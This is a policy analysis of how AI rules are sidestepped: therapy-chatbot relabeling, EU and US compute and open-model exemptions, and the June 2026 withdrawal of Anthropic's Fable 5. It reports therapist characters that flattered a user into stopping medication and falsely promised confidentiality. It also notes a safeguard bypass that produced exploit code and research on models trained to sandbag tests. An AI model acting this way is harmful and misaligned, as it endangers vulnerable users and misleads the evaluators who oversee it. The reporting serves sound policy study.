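The chatbot app Earkick is a clearer example of relabeling. Its makers at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted the term after users did, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, Earkick's website changed its description from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care," Shastri reported. Nevada had banned the word "counselor" for such products less than three months earlier. Shastri describes no change to the chatbot itself, whereas Puff Bar had changed the source of its nicotine to escape a definition. Earkick stayed available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found the law there "very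 muddy."

Relabeling does not completely defeat a law about claims, because a person who knows that an app isn't therapy may be less likely to put off seeing a doctor. But someone who already relies on the panda every night may never notice the new wording.

Some companies leave the market for reasons other than regulation. Yara AI shut down its mental health chatbot in 2025 because its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, concluded that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025).

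### What someone with depression can still use

Many people with depression can't get an appointment with a therapist. One expert estimates that the United States has 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A person in Illinois who can't get an appointment can still use at least three kinds of product.

General-purpose chatbots are the easiest substitute to find. In the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the law professor said that the Illinois law stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist, but that patients can still turn to ChatGPT. In other states, laws that require crisis protocols for companion chatbots may protect some of these users.

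The person could also choose a wellness app. A meditation guide such as Calm is lawful in Illinois, but its seller can't offer it as a treatment for depression. An app like Earkick may feel closer to therapy, and its legal status is less certain.

The third option is a "therapist" character on a companion platform. Offering one probably violates the law rather than falling outside its coverage. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, includes "Chatbots posing as 'therapists'" among the systems that Nevada's law prohibits.

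### A test of five "therapist" characters

Two consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested therapy characters on Character.AI (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*). One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their antidepressant and distrusted their psychiatrist. The researcher held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters (four therapists and a psychiatrist). Character.AI's counters showed between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions per character.

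Two of the five were more cautious at first but eventually supported the user's wish to come off the medication and supplied a personal plan for reducing the dose. When the user first suggested stopping, one of the therapist characters asked about side effects and whether the user had spoken to their doctor. Sixteen messages later it praised the user's bravery, and it later suggested forgetting "the professional advice for a moment."

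All five promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialize what users write. One character's profile described it as a licensed therapist. Character.AI did display warnings that the characters were not real professionals, and its rules prohibited characters that give medical advice.

Five conversations can't show how often this happens, and the researcher kept returning to stopping medication. The test is much better evidence that safeguards can fail in a long conversation, and many people would have long conversations with a therapist character. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. Hengesbach and Winters did not run the same script on ChatGPT or a purpose-built app, so the test doesn't show how the three compare.

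### Whether general-purpose chatbots are worse

Far more people use general-purpose chatbots for support than use apps like Ash. Hengesbach and Winters cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support, most commonly a general-purpose chatbot. They also cite an estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or another mental health emergency each week. That estimate counts users in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

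Some people in one study said general-purpose chatbots had improved their relationships or helped them heal from trauma. Another study linked heavier daily chatbot use to more loneliness and dependence, but lonely people may use chatbots more. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, about her suicidal thoughts and who later died. She already had a therapist, so a shortage of therapists doesn't explain why she turned to a chatbot.

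The best evidence for a tool built for therapy comes from a randomized trial of Therabot published in March 2025. After eight weeks, people who used it had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who didn't. But staff monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful, a safeguard that an ordinary app may not offer. Therabot was also not widely available.

The evidence for Ash is weaker. Slingshot's study with New York University researchers followed about 300 users, who reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). Aguilar (2025) covered the study in an article titled *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*. Slingshot told the FDA committee that 72% of users became less lonely over ten weeks, but its slides showed no comparison group. People often start using an app when they feel particularly bad, so some would have improved anyway.

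Slingshot also showed the committee examples it had chosen of side-by-side replies from Ash and an unnamed general-purpose chatbot. In one, a user who had just lost a job and a partner asked for the tallest building in Chicago. The general-purpose chatbot expressed sympathy and then named the building and its height. Ash asked whether the user was safe, which is an important difference.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial comparing a purpose-built tool with ChatGPT. Ash is probably safer than ChatGPT in the situations its designers prepared for, but whether its users recover better is much less certain. In the harm formula, *u* is probably somewhat higher than *h* for someone who moves from Ash to ChatGPT, though the size of the difference is unknown.

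### Whether the Illinois ban moved people to ChatGPT

The Popular Science headline *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* is very likely right, but that doesn't mean the ban increased chatbot use. The figures on emotional support aren't broken down by US state, so they can't show whether use rose in Illinois or Nevada after the bans.

Probably few people in Illinois lost access to Ash. It had 50,000 test users before its public launch, which came only about two weeks before Axios reported the block. If those users were spread evenly across the United States, about 2,000 lived in Illinois. By contrast, if one in twenty of the state's 12.7 million residents used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, that would be more than 600,000 people whose use the law probably did not cover. This group is therefore likely to be far larger than the group that lost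 Ash, although the ban may also have turned away people who would have joined Ash later.

Slingshot could help measure the displacement by asking people who were blocked from signing up in Illinois what they used instead, and asking the same of people in Indiana or Wisconsin who downloaded Ash but soon stopped using it. If many more of the Illinois group turned to ChatGPT, and fewer saw a human therapist or used nothing, the ban would be a likely reason.

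## Exemptions for open models and smaller training runs

How AI therapy laws apply to a product depends largely on what its seller claims about it. Other laws impose lighter duties for some models because their developers published them openly or used less computing power to train them. The EU AI Act uses both criteria, while the California and New York laws use computing power and the developer's revenue, but not openness.

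### What the EU waives for open models

The Act distinguishes models from systems, which are finished products built on models. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under a free and open-source license, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited." It doesn't cover systems that are banned, are high-risk or interact directly with people. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is still high-risk, and an open-source chatbot must still disclose that it is AI.

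For open general-purpose models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) waive three duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities;
- giving documentation to companies that build products on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

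The developer still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data, because releasing a model reveals little about either. None of the three exemptions applies if the model carries systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), which helps people who give away components that end up in high-risk systems.

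### What counts as open

To qualify for the open-model exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly. A license fails if it forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users ask for extra permission. A developer also fails to qualify if the model is available only on its own website and visitors have to pay or see advertisements. But it can sell optional services alongside a free download, and its license can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

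To qualify for the exemption, a license must give a moderately successful startup and a giant company the same rights, though it can require both to give credit. The license for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, requires a company that earns more than $20 million a month from a product built on the model to display the model's name, according to Digital Applied (2026). This license probably still qualifies because it only requires credit, but that is arguable because the requirement depends on revenue.

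The Act doesn't require developers to publish their training data. inno3, a French consultancy, calls this a minimalist definition that doesn't guarantee anyone could reproduce the model. Moonshot published the parameters and code of a later model, Kimi K3, but not its training data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Yew and colleagues warn that a firm could claim the exemption and still keep important details secret.

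### Thresholds for computing power and revenue

"Compute" here means the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterward. This gives a rough formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

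| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it | Exemption for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | About 10²³ | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Partial |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large developers | None |
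| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | None |

The first threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

California adds a revenue test. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A large company can't avoid those last two requirements by training the model in a small subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts.

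New York's original law also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the larger model was a frontier model and the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Legislators removed this clause in March 2026 and adopted California's definitions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

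### An estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4-Pro in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Using the 49 billion active parameters, the estimate is:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

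That figure is 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a tenth of California's and New York's thresholds. But it covers only the main stage of training, and later training could push the total over the EU threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a careful developer's estimate could put the total above or below the threshold.

According to The Decoder, DeepSeek published V4-Pro under the MIT license, which places almost no limits on use. If the model is below the threshold, it would probably qualify for the open-source exemption unless the Commission found that it carried systemic risk for another reason. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

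Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model's training compute is below a threshold. When a developer doesn't disclose enough, the research group Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2.

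### Why compute is becoming a worse guide to capability

Distillation gives a small training run some of the benefits of a large one. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate training text that isn't public, but not the compute used to train the larger "parent" model that generates it. The compute that counts is usually small. A parent with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens, or 2% of the systemic-risk threshold. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek used a form of distillation to merge ten specialist models into V4, so some of the compute behind V4's abilities may not count either.

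Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason longer each time someone uses it. Compute thresholds count the training that teaches a model to do this, but not the reasoning itself. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, which is why Epoch AI didn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because as training runs grow, it includes models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The first known model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

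The Commission knows about both problems. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models probably exceeded the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it, but it had not committed to an update by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) and had given low priority to the criteria for designation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*).

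Compute still has a big advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this.

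### How an openness standard affects developers

An exemption for open models could also change what developers release. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study this as a game between a general developer, which owns a model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes it for a particular job. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator sets an openness standard *θ* between 0 and 1, and a penalty *p* for falling short of it. The penalty can simply be the cost of duties from which open models are exempt.
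2. The developer and the specialist agree on a share *δ*, which determines how they divide the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses how open to make the model, from *ω* = 0 (closed) to *ω* = 1 (fully open).
4. The specialist improves the model's performance from *α*₀ to *α*₁. This costs less when the model is more open.

Revenue equals final performance. Let *ε* be the reputation a developer gains from openness and *k* the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. The payoffs are:

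Developer: (*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *kα*₁(1 − *ω*), minus *p* if *ω* < *θ*

Specialist: (1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − (*α*₁ − *α*₀)²/*ω* − *kα*₁*ω*

A developer that releases an open model gives up direct revenue and pays to prepare the release, but the specialist pays to run the model instead of the developer. Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak model (*α*₀ = 0.1, *k* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.1).

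| | No regulation | Standard of 0.6, penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's agreed share, *δ* | 53% | 97% |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

The developer and the specialist both do better under regulation, but they wouldn't reach this outcome on their own because the developer would have an incentive to keep the model closed. With a 97% share and no penalty, it would earn about 0.092 by keeping the model closed, compared with 0.058 by opening it. The specialist would expect the model to stay closed, so it would refuse the deal. The penalty cuts the developer's payoff from staying closed to 0.042, so the developer opens the model.

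The same penalty would not open a much stronger model. If *α*₀ is 1 and everything else stays the same, including the 97% share, the developer earns 0.87 by staying closed and paying the penalty, but loses about 0.10 by meeting the standard. More generally, the result depends on the model's performance and on how the standard compares with the penalty:

- For a weak model, a suitable standard and penalty can make both companies better off.
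- For a stronger one, a standard within reach can lead the developer to open up, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense.
- If the standard is too demanding for the penalty, the developer stays closed and pays, and both companies lose.
- If both are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

The model leaves out competing developers, safety risks and buyers who can switch products, so it is a better guide to what developers will release than to displacement. Applied to the EU, it suggests that the exemption will rarely lead a company to open a leading AI model, because the exemption saves only some paperwork and the cost of a representative, and saves nothing above the systemic-risk threshold.

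### When buyers would notice

Most people who use a chatbot would not know whether its model was exempt, because the waived duties mainly concern documents they never see. A company building a medical or hiring product might notice, because it needs information about the model to meet its own duties. However, an open model must still come with public information about its abilities and limits.

Buyers often have other reasons to choose open models. A standard reasoning task cost an average of $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to All About Industries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. A buyer who switches to an open model because it is cheaper is not responding to the exemption, even if the exemption reduces the developer's duties.

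Buyers would care more if a rule delayed a closed model or took it away, as the US restrictions of June 2026 did. They would also care if using an open model could get them into trouble. The Decoder reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, predicted US authorities would discourage regulated companies from using Chinese open-weight models, for example through Federal Reserve warnings about hidden backdoors. A bank might take such a warning seriously even if no law prohibited the model.

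There is no good evidence that either the EU exemption or the compute thresholds have pushed buyers toward less regulated models. Both do create gaps in coverage, which could matter more if duties on the largest models become expensive.

### The case for lighter duties

Open models let researchers study and modify them without asking the developer. Academic teams built early chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna on Meta's Llama models. Open models also help smaller companies compete. Cursor, a coding company, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential records to an outside company.

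The benefits of open models justify the EU's exemption fairly well, because it is narrow. Publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders inspect it in a way that a technical file would not. Having to appoint an EU representative might deter a university laboratory outside Europe from releasing a model in the EU. The argument is weaker for very capable models, since a developer can't recall parameters that people have downloaded. It therefore makes sense for the Act to withhold the exemption from models that carry systemic risk, provided that its threshold identifies those models.

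Size limits have a similar justification. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

### Exempt models and developers who are hard to reach

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and qualifies as open, DeepSeek can lawfully skip the waived duties, which is a coverage gap. If the model is above the threshold, DeepSeek has the full set of duties wherever it is based, and ignoring them would be noncompliance. The two situations look the same to a user. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026, but it may struggle to collect from a company with little business in Europe. The exemption can make collecting fines harder because an exempt foreign developer,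 which still has copyright duties, needs no EU representative whom the authorities could contact.

Sometimes the duties pass to a company that regulators can reach more easily. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's permitted uses, and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. The Commission also treats a company as a provider if the company modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor said that about a quarter of its model's compute came from Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model's. By this test, Cursor would have a provider's duties for its changes if it offered the model in the EU.

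A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. Large US platforms such as Databricks were likely to offer Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, so a customer could use a Chinese model through a familiar American company without dealing with the model's developer.

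## The June 2026 restrictions on frontier models

Legal exemptions for open models rarely give buyers a reason to switch, but losing access to a leading closed model might. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. OpenAI then limited the release of its next models at the government's request. News reports soon linked these restrictions to growing interest in Chinese open-weight models, but weekly traffic figures provide little evidence that the restrictions caused that growth.

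### The order and OpenAI's limited release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. Events then moved quickly:

- June 12: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that evening.
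- June 26: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to around 20 organizations.
- June 30: The Commerce Department withdrew its controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.
- July 9: OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available.

The order to Anthropic was binding, whereas OpenAI's limits were formally voluntary. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to approve customers before they could get access. Refusing would have been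 risky two weeks after the order to Anthropic. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default."

Buyers had little time to become dependent on either model before the restrictions. Most of Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and OpenAI's customers had never used GPT-5.6.

### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

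In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." An internet address suggests a user's location but not their nationality, and a company's account may serve employees of many nationalities. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check. Pornhub had made a similar choice when it blocked whole states instead of checking visitors' ages.

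American customers therefore had as much reason to look for a substitute as the foreigners the order targeted. If the order had lasted longer, some of these Americans might have regained access, but this might have burdened developers and their customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that both groups might need their own controls on users' nationality.

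### The security reasons and the objections

US officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use advanced models to find and exploit software flaws, according to DW. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

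The worry was reasonable, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government intervened in the release of GPT-5.6 for a similar reason: the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

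The evidence against Fable 5 was much weaker than the general worry. Anthropic found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the response was "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

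The order named two models. If Anthropic's tests are right, this left a large gap, because anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done could use a model the order didn't name.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set by statute.

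In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8, which may give some programmers a lasting reason to try other models.

### The fall from 55% to 33%

The best-known figures come from an Agence France-Presse story, which eNCA published as *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. The order came on June 12, so it can't explain the fall before then.

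The decline also began well before January. *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (宋, 2026), a July report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, cites research that puts the three companies' share at 72% a year earlier. 宋 also reports that among US companies on OpenRouter, Chinese models had 4.5% of traffic in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from February 8, 2026.

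OpenRouter covers only part of the market. It leaves out people who subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from developers or through a cloud provider, and companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. But its customers can change models unusually easily, so it would be one of the likelier places to see a large shift if the order had caused one.

### Traffic before, during and after the withdrawal

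Weekly figures are a better test than the January and June shares. The table uses totals that 宋 and colleagues at the National Business Daily calculated from OpenRouter's list of its most used models. The percentages are changes from the previous week.

| Week | Fable 5 | Chinese models, trillion tokens | US models, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–7 | Not yet released | 14.2 (+27%) | 3.2 (−25%) |
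| June 8–14 | Available June 9–12 | 18.4 (+30%) | 5.7 (+79%) |
| June 15–21 | Unavailable | 18.8 (+2%) | 5.8 (+1%) |
| June 22–28 | Unavailable | 20.4 (+8%) | 4.3 (−26%) |
| June 29–July 5 | Returned July 1 | 23.5 (+15%) | 4.3 (+1%) |
| July 6–12 | Available | 27.6 (+18%) | 6.3 (+48%) |

Growth in the use of Chinese models slowed sharply after June 12 and picked up after Fable 5 returned. It should have sped up after June 12 if many buyers had replaced Fable 5 with Chinese models. Chinese models on the list had 41% of all OpenRouter traffic in the week of the order, 40% and 44% in the two full weeks without Fable 5, and 50% in the week it came back. They had already been ahead of US models since late April, six weeks before the order, as 宋 reported on June 8.

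Some of Fable 5's users probably went back to an older Anthropic model. Traffic to Claude Opus 4.8 rose by 36% in the first full week of the withdrawal, according to 宋, compared with 8% the week before. The gain of about 0.45 trillion tokens was slightly more than that of all the Chinese models on the list combined. Opus 4.8 was only a few weeks old and might have grown anyway. Anyone who did move to it stayed with the same developer, under much the same scrutiny, so this would hardly count as displacement.

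The model most likely to have gained users because of the order is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released five days later, on June 17. Shen (2026) suggested on June 23, in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, that the shutdown could help it gain ground. The model's traffic rose by 66% that week, to 2.1 trillion tokens. But it would probably have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale, because new models often grow quickly and GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open model on a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

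The national totals are rough because they include a model's traffic only while it is on the list. GLM-5.2 joined in the week of June 22 and added more than the 1.6 trillion rise in the Chinese total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the same week, which may account for most of the US fall.

Companies might also have needed a few weeks to test a replacement, so some displacement might not appear until July. But nearly three quarters of the Chinese increase in the week of July 6 came from Tencent's Hy3, which was free for a limited time. Almost all the US increase came from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra joining the list. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so these national totals don't separate open models from closed ones.

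OpenRouter could settle much of this with its own records. It could identify the apps that used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12, see which models they used while Fable 5 was unavailable, and check whether they returned to it in July. It could then compare them with similar apps that had never used Fable 5.

### What buyers said about switching

Companies that moved to Chinese models mostly cited cost. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), which summarizes CNBC reporting. Coinbase and Shopify also used Chinese models to cut costs.

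Some testimony suggests that the withdrawal itself affected buyers. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music startup Stems Labs, told AFP that it "was a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable." AFP didn't report that either switched because of the order. Buyers wary of relying on one model might keep an open model as a backup and use it only when a closed one becomes unavailable, which would barely show in traffic figures.

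OpenRouter's customers respond strongly to price. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its new family, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%. Luna's traffic grew more than fivefold in the week of July 27, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑* (2026). The week before, when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both available, US models on the list had 2.3 trillion tokens, less than in either full week of the withdrawal.

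### How close the substitutes were

In July 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated that Chinese models trailed US ones by six to nine months, a longer gap than Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, roughly fits these estimates. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers rated it roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026.

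The gap matters less for routine work. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told the National Business Daily that leading Chinese open models could already handle most ordinary business needs. A company that used Fable 5 to sort invoices could easily have switched to one of these models, though it could also have used Opus 4.8. But a security team that needed the abilities of Mythos 5 had no equal substitute.

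If open models catch up in four to nine months, an order to withdraw a closed model can delay foreign governments' access to its abilities by only about that long, unless open developers hold back. They might hold back. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that China would not want models at the level of Mythos to be open either, if they are considered risky.

### Whether the substitutes got less scrutiny

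The scrutiny an open-weight model gets depends partly on who runs it. Buyers can use it through a hosting company, as OpenRouter's customers do, or download it and run it themselves.

| | Fable 5 | Open-weight model on a host's computers | Open-weight model on the buyer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Anthropic screens requests and investigates attacks | The host can monitor | Only the buyer can monitor |
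| Safety testing | US and UK government bodies and private testers tried to defeat its safeguards before release | Varies by developer, and the host can add safeguards | Varies by developer, and the buyer can remove safeguards |
| Customers' data | Anthropic keeps it for 30 days | The host receives it | It stays with the buyer |
| Power to withdraw | Anthropic can switch it off for everyone | The host can stop offering it, but others can continue | Nobody outside can take it back |

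A downloaded model gets much less scrutiny in three of these respects, but it protects customers' data better. A hosted model is closer to Fable 5, especially if the host watches for misuse, but the buyer has to trust the host with its data.

For most buyers, the change in harm would be small. A music startup is no more dangerous when nobody monitors its requests, so *u* in the harm formula is about equal to *h*. The concern is the few users who want to attack computer systems. They gain a lot from a model without monitoring, but they were also the most likely to have chosen one before the order.

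### Later US moves against Chinese models

On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so any distillation from it would have had to be quick. If he is right, better security at Anthropic could make future open substitutes less capable.

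Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to them. Stout argues that these tools work poorly against open models. An Entity List designation doesn't stop an American from downloading a public file, and a ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials. The government has a better chance of restricting services and payments.

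Restrictions on services might push some buyers back to American models, but others could download the same Chinese model and run it themselves. Those buyers would move from a service whose operator can watch for misuse to a copy that nobody else can monitor or switch off.

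## Ways to write rules that leave less room for substitution

The June 2026 order covered two models and left similar ones available. Legislators can leave less room for substitution by writing rules that also cover the substitutes, make them harder to access, or give users less reason to switch.

### Definitions based on function or capability

When a rule defines a product by what it does or can do, sellers can't easily avoid the rule by relabeling the product. They would have to make it less useful. California's SB 243 takes this approach by covering chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs." Other legislators rely on the developer's intent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) lists the federal GUARD Act and bills in five states that cover a chatbot if its developer designed or marketed it to simulate a personal or emotional relationship.

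Wang and colleagues make a general case for technology-neutral rules, which govern activities and their consequences instead of particular techniques. The crops that seed producers developed to get around EU rules on genetic modification, for example, may have been as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on technical features only if three conditions hold:

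- a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits outweigh the harms.

A threshold for models that might help someone build a biological weapon could qualify, because a rule that applied only after the harm would come too late.

Definitions based on use can cover far too much, though. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

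Capability is also harder to check than a label. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator or court disregard a change a company made mainly to escape a rule. The EU AI Act has a limited version in its preamble, which lists preventing circumvention as a reason to cover the output of foreign systems.

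Yew and colleagues want the EU to do more through amendments, technical standards and enforcement:

- State that an AI system stays in scope if a company adds a "veneer," such as a person who passes on its advice or a layer of ordinary software.
- Add criteria to the research and open-source exemptions so that they serve their original aims.
- Consider requiring independent assessors, instead of providers, to judge risk.
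- Specify how to count computing power when a developer spreads training across many machines.

A broad clause would require officials to judge why a company changed its product. Some changes that avoid a rule are improvements, such as replacing an opaque hiring model with readable rules, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. A clause that names specific moves, such as adding a reviewer who never overrules the software, is easier to apply fairly, but companies can look for moves it doesn't name.

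### A power to designate products

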